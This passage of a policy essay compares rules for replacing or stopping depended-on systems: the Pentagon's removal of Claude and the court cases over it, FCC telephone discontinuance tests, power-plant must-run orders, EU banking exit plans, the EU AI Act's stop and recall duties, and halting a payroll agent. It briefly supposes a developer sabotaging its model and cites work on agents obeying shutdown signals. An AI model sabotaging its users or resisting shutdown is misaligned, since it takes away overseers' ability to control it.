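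On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California ended the civilian ban with a preliminary injunction that restored the position before Trump's order. Most agencies had gone less than a month without Claude. The injunction left them free to stop using it for lawful reasons of their own.

### An exemption where no alternative exists

The military phase-out included something close to a successor rule. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave all Pentagon units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but she allowed exemptions for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists." A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a risk management plan, and only Davies could approve it. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that she expected to grant exemptions only in rare and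 extraordinary circumstances.

Davies's memo reverses the burden that Germany's Article 67 puts on a chancellor's opponents. Claude must be removed unless those who want to keep it can show that no alternative will work. Both rules protect against a gap, but under the Pentagon's version a unit that liked Claude could not keep it by delaying the search for a replacement, provided that Davies checked the unit's claims.

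The fixed deadline mattered for the same reason. If the order had required units to remove Claude only once a replacement was ready, each unit could have decided for itself that none was. A deadline forces units to start the work, and exemptions cover cases where they cannot finish in time. The weak point is that the memo in which Davies declared Claude an unacceptable risk also made her the only judge of exemptions, so a unit with a good case might have struggled to get a fair hearing.

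### Seven months to remove one supplier

The Pentagon missed its original deadline of 27 August, when Hegseth's six months would have ended. Davies's first memo moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April, a week after Lin's injunction, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. That moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

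Passing the order down and finding out where Claude was being used took much of the time. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long. In July, its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove the products by 1 September. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor might not know that one of its applications relied on Claude. Any successor rule would face this problem, because nobody can prepare a replacement for a system without knowing where people use it.

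The replacements were not ready in February either. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic, but *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. By 11 September, the Pentagon expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October and had begun to deploy models adapted for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

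On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Relaying the BBC's story in the Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) writes that the Pentagon took time to stop using Claude because it was built into many systems, including Maven, a Palantir data platform that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. OpenAI, Google and xAI had taken on more of the work.

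### Two courts, two answers

While the military was removing Claude, Anthropic challenged the orders in two courts under different laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair procedure beforehand. She also found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Her ruling covers the government-wide ban and one of the two legal bases for the designation. It does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, because she accepted that the military may choose its own supplier.

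The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation's other legal basis, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of managing military technology from a courtroom during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

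On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The military exclusion remains in force for now. The Pentagon has already moved its work to other suppliers and would have little reason to move it back even if Anthropic wins.

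### Fast and slow removal

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at civilian agencies | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the order | 12 June 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| Time allowed | None | None | Six months, later extended to 29 September |
| Replacement available that day | Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model | Varied, and some agencies had not looked | No other company's model in use on classified systems |
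| Result | Fable 5 back on 1 July | Court blocked the ban on 26 March | Claude gone by early October |

The government's timing matched how much people depended on each model more closely than how dangerous it said the model was. It stopped Fable 5 overnight, when few people could yet have depended on it. It called Claude an unacceptable risk to every military system, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, but then kept using it for seven months, partly in wartime.

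One can defend this, because analysts who suddenly lost the tool that sorted their intelligence reports might have missed something, and people might have died as a result. The Pentagon may have judged that danger greater than the risk of sabotage, but that means it considered the risk of sabotage tolerable for half a year. Lin went further and found that the government had not truly feared sabotage, based on other conduct that did not fit the label. The day after the designation became final, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

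A six-month transition was reasonable if the real dispute was over contract terms, but would have been far too long if Anthropic had been a saboteur. In that case, the Pentagon would have needed a fallback it could switch to immediately. It apparently had none for most of its classified work, and so lacked the "replaceability" that *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* calls for.

A strict successor rule would have let the Pentagon keep using Claude while it searched for a replacement, much as it did anyway. The rule would also have strengthened Anthropic's position in the negotiations. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military decisions, and the rule would have given it a temporary veto over its own dismissal. No other company's model was in use on the classified systems in February, so the Pentagon could not have dropped Claude until a competitor's model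 had passed its tests, and Anthropic would have known this.

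## Telephone lines, power plants and banks: replacement rules for services people depend on

When the US government ordered agencies to drop Claude in February 2026, it did not have to show that the agencies could manage without it. Some older industries have stricter rules. American telephone companies need permission to end a service, and whether they get it depends largely on what customers could use instead. Grid operators can pay a power plant to stay open until the grid can do without it. Banks in the European Union must plan well in advance how they would leave an important technology supplier.

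### Permission to end a telephone service

Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a telephone company may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" a service without approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. Congress added this requirement in 1943, when it allowed telegraph companies to merge and feared that the mergers would reduce wartime service.

The FCC normally approves an application to end a service unless customers would be left without "a reasonable substitute" or the public would suffer in some other way. It traditionally weighs five factors: what it costs the company to continue, how much people need the service, how much they need the particular equipment, whether adequate alternatives exist, and whether those cost more (FCC, 2016). The lack of a replacement therefore counts heavily against an application but does not automatically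 defeat it, whereas under a strict successor rule it would.

Companies later wanted to replace whole copper networks with newer technology, which made it harder to judge whether a replacement was adequate. In October 2012, Superstorm Sandy destroyed copper lines on Fire Island, near New York City. Verizon proposed to replace them permanently with Voice Link, a home telephone service that runs over the mobile network. Verizon warned in its terms that congestion could block calls to 911, the emergency number. The company dropped the plan in September 2013.

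### What counted as adequate in 2016

In 2016 the Commission adopted a detailed, optional test for replacing traditional telephone service with an internet-based or wireless one. If a replacement passed, the application could receive automatic approval after 31 or 60 days, depending on the company's market power. Otherwise the company faced a full review with no deadline.

The test had three parts, and a replacement had to pass all of them so that customers would not need to combine several services.

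| Part | Criterion | What the company had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Network quality | Delay | Data makes a round trip in 100 milliseconds or less in 95% of peak-time measurements |
| Network quality | Lost data | The network loses no more than 1% of data |
| Network quality | Availability | The service works 99.99% of the time |
| Network quality | Coverage | Every affected customer can get a replacement |
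| Critical functions | Emergency calls | The service meets federal 911 rules, including those on locating callers and backup power |
| Critical functions | Security | Customers have protection comparable to that of the old service |
| Critical functions | Accessibility | The service meets the rules on use by people with disabilities |
| Compatibility | Key applications | The service works with equipment such as home alarms and medical monitors |

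The FCC defined availability with a formula:

availability = 1 − (trouble reports × average repair time) / (number of lines × length of the test)

In the Commission's example, a company observes 100 lines for 30 days, or 72,000 line-hours. Five lines fail, and each takes five hours to repair, so the company loses 25 line-hours. Availability is therefore about 99.965%, below the required 99.99%, which would allow a loss of only about seven line-hours.

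Availability of 99.99% allows a single customer about 53 minutes without service a year. Alarm companies and others wanted 99.999%, or about five minutes, but the Commission refused to hold new networks to a higher standard than the old ones. It also rejected a telecoms union's proposal of 98%, which would have allowed more than seven days.

The Commission added a criterion for wireless services like Voice Link. On at least 95% of days, the company had to keep the share of calls blocked by congestion below 1% during the busiest hour. In a summer resort, it had to measure this during the busy season.

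Companies had to run performance tests for 30 days at 50 homes and 50 businesses, chosen as randomly as possible, and publish the results. The Commission reasoned that a shorter test would let a company tune its network for the customers taking part. Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer could show good performance in other ways. A company that narrowly missed a benchmark could argue that its service was "substantially similar" overall.

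This approach avoids part of the argument over whether newer models were equivalent to GPT-4o. The Commission listed the functions that had to survive and said how to measure most of them, rather than asking whether customers liked the new service as much. A hospital could do the same for its scan-sorting model by setting a maximum share of missed strokes, but it is much harder to write such a criterion for a chatbot's warmth.

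### Eight years before the first application

Hardly anyone used the test. AT&T filed the first application in 2024, nearly eight years after the Commission adopted the test, and had to spend several months on testing before it could file. In 2018 the Commission had added an easier route for companies whose customers would have several alternatives, but companies used it only eight times in nearly seven years.

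The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) concludes that the 2016 test caused confusion and may have kept companies from applying. That is plausible, but AT&T's application shows that a large company could meet the standard. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed loosening the rules, supported that application.

Companies can also avoid any replacement test by waiting for a service to lose its customers. Since 2018, they have generally needed no approval to end a service that has had no customers and no reasonable requests for 30 days. A company can stop selling an old service to new customers, a practice called grandfathering, and wait for the existing ones to leave. Grandfathering used to require a separate application, but in 2025 FCC staff waived that requirement for some services and the FCC proposed making the waiver permanent. A successor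 rule for AI would have a similar gap if a developer could close a model to new customers and let it decline until nobody objected to its removal.

### From testing to certification

In March 2026 the Commission voted to replace both tests and to make the grandfathering relief permanent. Under the new rule, a company can get automatic approval after 31 days if it certifies that customers at every location can get at least one of the following:

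- internet-based telephone service from a provider that owns or leases its network connections
- mobile service with speeds of at least 5 megabits per second for downloads and 1 for uploads
- telephone service that a provider must offer in return for certain federal subsidies
- another service from the same company that performs similarly in the company's own tests
- a widely available service from another company that performs similarly, judging by public information.

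In 2016 the Commission refused to presume that any technology was adequate, because the same technology can work well in one network and badly in another. Ten years later it presumed that internet-based and mobile service were adequate. It argued that the market had shown this, since about 76% of American adults lived in households with only mobile phones by the end of 2023.

Critics replied that a popular technology may still fail particular customers. Public Knowledge warned that a mobile service can drop calls so often that it is unusable, even if it technically reaches 911. An association of rural providers said coverage maps were still unreliable in many rural areas. The alarm industry counted five million installed panels that still dial out over telephone lines. The 2016 compatibility requirement for such equipment had expired in 2025, and the Commission declined to impose a new one.

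The FCC answered that customers can object, and that its staff can then take an application off the fast track. But customers have only 15 days after the public notice to object. The old test required a company to prove that its replacement worked, whereas the new rule leaves much of the checking to customers who may not have tried the replacement yet.

The Federal Register (2026) notice delays the new test and the repeal of the 2016 test until the Commission announces an effective date. The rest of the order took effect on 20 May 2026.

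### Who pays for the old network, and what happens in an emergency

The telephone company bears the immediate cost of delay. The FCC's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) cites one provider that reports spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. Carr expects companies to invest the money they save by retiring such lines in modern networks. AARP, which represents older Americans, countered that companies might pay it to shareholders instead.

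This cost gives the company a reason to find a replacement, but also a reason to call a poor one adequate. That makes it risky to rely on the company's own certification. An AI developer that had to keep an old model running would have the same two incentives.

In an emergency, a company can get permission after service has stopped. It can apply up to 65 days after a storm, a theft or another event beyond its control. The permission starts on the day the company applies and lasts 60 days unless the Commission objects within 15 days. The company can ask to renew it. Thefts of copper wire led to 11 such applications in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

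Under the 2026 order, a company could then end the service permanently if it had gone 60 days without customers or reasonable requests for service and an adequate replacement was available throughout the area. Public Knowledge and the union wanted a six-month wait and each customer's explicit consent. The Commission considered this too burdensome, partly because some customers would have moved away or would not respond. But customers without a working line may switch to another provider because they cannot wait, and the company could cite their departure as a reason not to repair the line.

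The emergency procedure covers lines that have already failed. It does little to help a company that wants to cut off a working line because it has become dangerous. Telephone regulators rarely face that problem, since a telephone line does most harm when it stops working. Requiring a replacement before a shutdown therefore poses little safety risk for telephone lines, but it would pose a greater risk for a hospital model that misses strokes.

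### Paying a power plant to stay open

Closing a power plant can also leave people without electricity if the grid cannot bring in enough from elsewhere. In much of the United States, an owner must notify the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand, before closing a plant. The operator simulates the grid without the plant. If power lines would overload or the voltage would fall too low, the operator looks for a remedy, usually new lines or other equipment.

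If the remedy will not be ready in time, the operator can offer the owner a reliability-must-run agreement. The plant stays open until the grid can do without it, and electricity customers in the area pay its costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, must approve the payments. Talen Energy, for example, planned to close its Brandon Shores coal plant near Baltimore in June 2025. The grid operator, PJM, needed it until new transmission lines were ready, so Talen agreed to keep it available until May 2029 for about $145 million a year.

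Such an agreement resembles a successor rule, but it usefully pays the incumbent to stay and lets a grid operator that does not own the plant decide when the grid can manage without it. However, it also gives the owner of an indispensable plant strong bargaining power, as a strict successor rule would have given Anthropic at the Pentagon. In PJM's region, an owner can even refuse the offer and close the plant.

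None of this prevents a plant from stopping suddenly. Grid operators keep spare capacity so that the system can survive the unexpected loss of a large generating unit. If a boiler becomes unsafe, staff can shut it down immediately while other plants make up the difference. The long search for a successor is needed only for permanent closure. Similarly, a hospital with a practised rota of radiologists could switch off an AI system immediately and would need to search for a successor only if it retired the system permanently.

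### Seven orders for one coal plant

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was supposed to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had bought a large gas plant to replace much of its output, and the regional grid operator, MISO, had not required Campbell to stay open. On 23 May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to remain available.

Wright used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department order power plants to run in an emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the department can renew it. Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that Wright issued the seventh order for Campbell on 13 November 2026. It runs until 12 February 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running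 through February* (2026).

Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open, as Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Over almost 18 months, that is at least $550,000 a day. Environmental groups put the figure at more than $600,000 a day and say that families across the Midwest pay it. The Energy Department nevertheless says that the order reduces energy costs in its announcement, *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026).

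Wright argues that the region needs Campbell to prevent blackouts. The environmental groups reply that there is no evidence the plant has ever been needed to avoid a grid emergency. Both could be right, since a reserve can be worth having even if it has never been used, and a closed plant is hard to reopen in a cold spell. But the same case could be made for keeping almost any plant at the end of its life. Daly also describes the order as one of several steps the Trump administration has taken to support the coal industry.

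On 11 September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down an earlier order for the plant as an unjustified expansion of the department's emergency powers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Nixes Energy Dept.'s Order To Keep Coal Plant Open*. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued its November order in the meantime. The court has since rejected the department's attempt to overturn the ruling, Howland (2026) reports in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*.

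Campbell's owner had arranged a replacement, but the department could disregard it because the department decided whether the region had enough power. The department also did not pay for the delay. A successor rule for AI would carry the same risk if an official who wanted to keep a model in use could reject every replacement at someone else's expense. The rule would need an independent judge of whether a replacement is adequate, and a limit on how often anyone could extend the old model's use.

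An emergency order does not force staff to run a boiler that is about to fail, but ordinary pollution is not a reason to shut the plant down. The law protects a plant from penalties if it breaks environmental rules while obeying such an order, although the department must try to limit the damage. The pollution therefore harms people living nearby, and electricity bills do not reflect that harm.

### Banks must prepare before they want to leave

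The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Article 28 requires these firms, as customers, to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a "critical or important" function.

The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or giving its clients a worse service. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move its data and work to another supplier or bring them in-house. It must put the plan in writing, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm also needs contingency measures to keep operating if the supplier fails or the service deteriorates.

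Suppose a bank uses an AI model to spot fraudulent payments. Its exit plan could name another company's model that the bank has already tested on last year's payments. As a fallback, the bank could keep a simpler program that holds payments above a set amount until a person checks them. If the current model began to miss fraud, the bank could switch to the simpler program that day and take more time to move to the other company's model.

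The bank pays for this preparation even if it never leaves the supplier. The bank also does its own vetting of the replacement, though its supervisor can examine the plan. DORA sets no numerical benchmarks like the FCC's, so one bank might run its payments through the alternative for a week while another only discusses the move in a meeting, and a supervisor would have to notice the difference.

Under DORA, a bank can stop using a dangerous service before it has a replacement in place. Contracts for critical functions must let firms terminate if, for example, the supplier proves to have serious security weaknesses. They must also require the supplier to keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves away, though the firm does not have to keep using it.

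Financial supervisors have less freedom to act quickly. As a last resort, they can order firms to suspend or end their use of a supplier that EU authorities have designated as critical. Before doing so, they must consider whether stopping would endanger the firms' operations, and they must give firms the time they need to carry out their exit plans. A bank is therefore more likely than its supervisor to make an urgent stop.

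### Whether the banking rules reach AI suppliers

DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, confirmed in non-binding guidance in December 2025 that financial firms should manage the risks of AI systems under DORA. But the exit requirement applies only if the model supports a critical or important function. A bank would need an exit plan for a model that screens payments, but probably not for one that drafts internal memos. Each bank decides for itself whether a function qualifies, and might be slow to revise that decision as staff come to rely on a tool that began as a convenience.

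European authorities also supervise some technology suppliers directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the listed cloud services, so the authorities oversee the cloud providers more closely than the models' developers.

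The June 2026 order against Fable 5 shows why a bank would need more than a good contract. A contractual transition period could not have obliged Anthropic to breach US export controls to keep serving a European bank. The bank would have needed a working fallback that evening, preferably one that did not depend on another American supplier. The same fallback would help if a European authority withdrew the model under the EU's AI Act.

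## The EU AI Act: a duty to be able to stop

EU financial supervisors must give a bank time to carry out its exit plan before it drops a supplier. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, has no such rule. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can stop them, and deployers to stop using a system that may be dangerous. It also lets authorities order a system off the market. Nobody has to name a successor before stopping or withdrawing a system. Most of these duties do not apply yet.

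### What applies in December 2026

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group consists of systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency (triage). The second consists of systems that are products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products, if an outside body must assess the product.

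The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

| Provision | Who acts | What it provides | Applies from |
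|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Developer | Human overseers can interrupt the system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 15 | Developer | The system withstands errors and attacks | Same dates |
| Article 20 | Developer | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act | Same dates |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Suspend use of a system that may present a risk | Same dates |
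| Article 79 | National authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | European Commission | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

This timetable limits what authorities can stop. They have had their Article 79 powers since August, but they can normally order a stop only after finding that a system breaks the Act, and the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For now, the powers are most useful against breaches of the Act's transparency rules and against prohibited systems, which since 2 December 2026 have included systems made to generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

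Many high-risk systems may escape the new duties even after 2027. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The developer can keep selling new copies of the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The exemption could discourage repairs, because redesigning an old system to fix a flaw might bring it under the full set of rules.

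Medical products may also get special treatment. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements. That could affect Articles 14, 15 and 20, but not the deployer's duty under Article 26 to suspend use.

### From a stop button to a recall

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer (the "provider") to design and deliver a high-risk system so that the deployer's overseers can disregard or reverse its output. The overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

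The article does not define a safe state. In such a state, a robot arm might hold still, and a triage system might leave the current queue on the screen with a warning that the ranking is out of date, so nurses do not have to start from an empty list. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less.

Article 20 covers every copy of a system. A developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Under the Act's narrow definitions, withdrawing a system means stopping its supply to further customers, while recalling it means getting it back from customers who already have it or putting it out of use. A hospital could therefore keep running a system that the developer had only withdrawn.

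Article 20 requires the developer to inform deployers of what it is doing but sets no notice period. A hospital that would get months of warning before a routine retirement might get none if the developer disables the system under this article. If the developer can correct the fault quickly, the hospital may not lose the system at all.

Article 26 is close to the reverse of a successor rule. If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and it "shall suspend the use of that system". The deployer does not need proof, and there is no exception for deployers that have nothing else to use.

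Still, the deployer does not have to stop for every harm. The Act takes its definition of risk from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which counts only harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose. A hospital could argue that an imperfect triage system is acceptable if sorting patients without it would be worse. That may sometimes be true, but a hospital that has neglected its fallback could then use that neglect to justify continuing to use the system.

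### When an authority orders the stop

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products that are already on sale. Article 79 sets out what they do about a risky AI system:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not comply, the authority requires the developer or another responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no later than 15 working days, or sooner if a product law says so.
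3. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority itself restricts or bans the system in its country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For prohibited practices, they have 30 days.

A company has at most 15 working days to comply, but an authority could demand a recall within two days, so customers are not guaranteed three weeks to prepare. The article sets no deadline for the evaluation, so a dangerous system could stay on sale for months while officials test it. Article 82 also lets authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

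The 2026 amendments put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before taking such a system off that country's market. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering before it formally finds a breach. It can accept binding commitments from the company and close the case, which may avoid a stop.

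Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, on which other companies build their own products. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer first. If the developer refuses the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

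A recall under Article 93 could affect far more people than the recall of a single product. A hospital's triage system might pass every test and still stop working because the Commission ordered the model it runs on off the market. The Commission would have good reason to consider customers like the hospital when deciding what action is appropriate, but Article 93 does not require it to check whether they have a replacement.

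### How far the Act protects continuity

Among these provisions, only Article 15 mentions backups. It requires high-risk systems to be robust. Developers "may" achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*), but they can choose another method. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules more generally.

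Even if the developer provides a backup, it may not help a deployer that has to suspend the system. Redundancy often means a second copy that takes over when the first one crashes. If the model underrates certain patients, its copy will too, so the deployer would need a backup that works differently.

Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, offers some protection against hasty orders. An authority may not go further than it needs to, so a court could annul a recall if a software update would plainly have removed the danger. The authority can also consider the lack of a replacement, much as the FCC does when a telephone company wants to end a service. But this is one factor among several and does not give customers a right to keep the system.

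The right to be heard is more definite. Under Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, which also applies to measures under the AI Act, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

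Anthropic wanted a right like this in June 2026, when the US government gave no details of its security concern about Fable 5. An EU authority would have had to give its reasons, though it could have acted just as fast in an emergency. The right protects the company that receives the order. If that company is the developer, the hospitals that use its system have no equal right to be heard.

Article 46 makes it easier to bring in a successor. An authority can let a high-risk system into use for a limited time before its formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. For medical devices, the exceptions in medical device law apply instead. A hospital that had to stop one system might therefore get a replacement sooner, if one already existed.

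### A triage system that underrates one group

Suppose it is 2029, and an emergency department uses a triage system that came onto the market that year. A nurse reviewing recent cases finds that it rates older women with heart attacks as less urgent than men with similar symptoms and test results. The Act would then require the following:

| Who | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Tell the developer and the authority, and suspend use | Without undue delay |
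| Hospital, if it identifies a serious incident such as a death | Tell the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Developer | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it breaks the Act, inform other hospitals, and investigate the cause | Immediately |
| Developer, after a serious incident | Report it to the authority | Within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died |
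| Authority | Evaluate the system, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups, and involve the bodies that protect fundamental rights | No fixed deadline |
| Developer, if the authority finds a breach | Carry out the correction, withdrawal or recall | Within 15 working days at most |

If the system is also a medical device, the developer reports deaths and injuries mainly under medical device law. If the developer also made the underlying model and the system is not a medical device, the AI Office takes the place of the national authority.

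Article 14 lets nurses override the ranking and move a woman to the front of the queue as soon as they doubt the ranking, without waiting for any of these steps. That protects the patients they notice have been ranked wrongly, but the error is dangerous because staff usually trust the ranking.

The hospital might want to suspend the system only for older women and keep using it for everyone else. Article 26 refers to suspending the system and does not mention partial suspension. Partial suspension would also be hard to do well, because a queue ranks patients against each other. If the system ranks some of these women too low, it ranks other patients too high. Nurses would also have to merge their own ranking of the women with the system's ranking of everyone else.

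Once the hospital suspends the system, staff have to sort all the patients themselves. If they have kept in practice and enough of them are on duty, patients may hardly notice. If the hospital has cut its triage staff because the software did the work, everyone may wait longer, including the women the suspension is meant to protect. The AI Act does not require the hospital to prepare for this. Other laws may, such as the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive, which requires larger healthcare providers to plan how to keep their services running.

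The hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so it could use them to find women whom the system underrated and who then waited too long or went home without treatment. None of these articles requires the hospital to contact these women. That duty would have to come from national health law or medical ethics.

The suspension could last a long time. The developer might retrain the model on more cases of heart attacks in women, but a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new formal assessment. Under a strict successor rule, the hospital would keep using the faulty ranking during that wait, and women would remain at risk. Suspending the system under the AI Act protects them from the faulty ranking, but all patients then depend on how well the hospital can manage without it.

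If the nurse had discovered the same thing in December 2026, the Act would not yet have required the hospital to suspend the system or the developer to recall it. Any such duty would have had to come from medical device law or national health law.

### NIST's advice on deactivation

The US standards institute NIST gives more practical advice on what should happen after the stop. Its AI Risk Management Framework guides organisations that build or use AI. *Manage*, part of the accompanying playbook, covers how to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not perform as intended. An organisation might do this, for example, because a risk exceeds the level it has decided to tolerate or because nobody can reduce a danger in time.

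NIST recommends that organisations:

- decide in advance which incidents should trigger a stop, and who is responsible for it
- regularly review their plans for backup systems that keep the work going
- work out which other systems and people a stop would affect
- preserve the evidence and look for the root cause
- set criteria for bringing a corrected system back.

It also suggests considering alternatives that do not use AI. An emergency department could follow this advice by checking each month how its system rates men and women with the same diagnosis, and by setting the gap at which it will switch the system off. It could also run one shift a month without the system, so that nurses stay in practice at sorting patients themselves.

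NIST advises organisations to decommission systems that exceed their risk tolerance, and it doesn't make having a backup a precondition. It treats continuity as something to plan beforehand, which is closer to the EU's banking rules than to a successor rule. But NIST says the playbook's suggestions are voluntary, and a hospital can adopt as many or as few as it likes. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

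## Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

When a hospital suspends a triage system, nurses can start sorting patients themselves. Stopping an agent is messier, because it may leave half-finished transactions, open accounts and other agents waiting for its results. A developer that retires a model avoids most of this by announcing the date in advance, so customers have time to finish or move their work, but an agent may have to stop within minutes.

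### A payroll run stopped halfway

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its 400 employees each month. The agent calculates each person's pay, sends the transfers through the company's bank, and passes the total to a second agent that keeps the accounts. After 230 confirmed transfers, a manager notices that the agent is deducting too little tax and stops it. The agent has just sent the 231st transfer, and the bank has not yet replied.

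| What the agent leaves behind | What staff have to do |
|---|---|
| 230 confirmed transfers with too little tax deducted | Correct the tax, perhaps in next month's pay |
| 1 transfer with no reply from the bank | Find out whether it went through before sending it again |
| 169 employees without pay | Pay them some other way by payday |
| Working access to the company's bank account | Revoke it |
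| An accounting agent waiting for the total | Tell it that the run is incomplete, or stop it too |

The manager can stop the agent without having a successor ready. The unpaid employees still need their money, but as a fallback the company can pay them the same amount as last month and correct the difference later. Under a strict successor rule, the agent would keep making wrong payments until another payroll system had passed its tests.

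The best moment to stop the agent is after the bank has confirmed one payment and before the agent sends the next, because no transfer is then in doubt. These safe stopping points come every few seconds in a payroll run, so waiting for one allows at most one more wrong payment. But if the agent were sending wages to a thief, the manager should stop it immediately and sort out the uncertain transfer afterwards.

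Other tasks have fewer safe stopping points. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. If it immediately gives up control of the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state, but somebody still has to determine what that state is for each task.

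### A record of what the agent has done

Whoever takes over the payroll needs a handover record that lists the completed payments, the remaining ones, the one whose outcome is uncertain, and every account the agent could use. The uncertain payment is the hardest to deal with, because if the bank made the transfer but its reply got lost, repeating the transfer pays the employee twice.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it is safe to retry an action if there is evidence that the first attempt never took effect, if repeating the action doesn't change the result, or if the receiving service recognises and discards duplicates. If none of these is true, staff should ask the bank before retrying.

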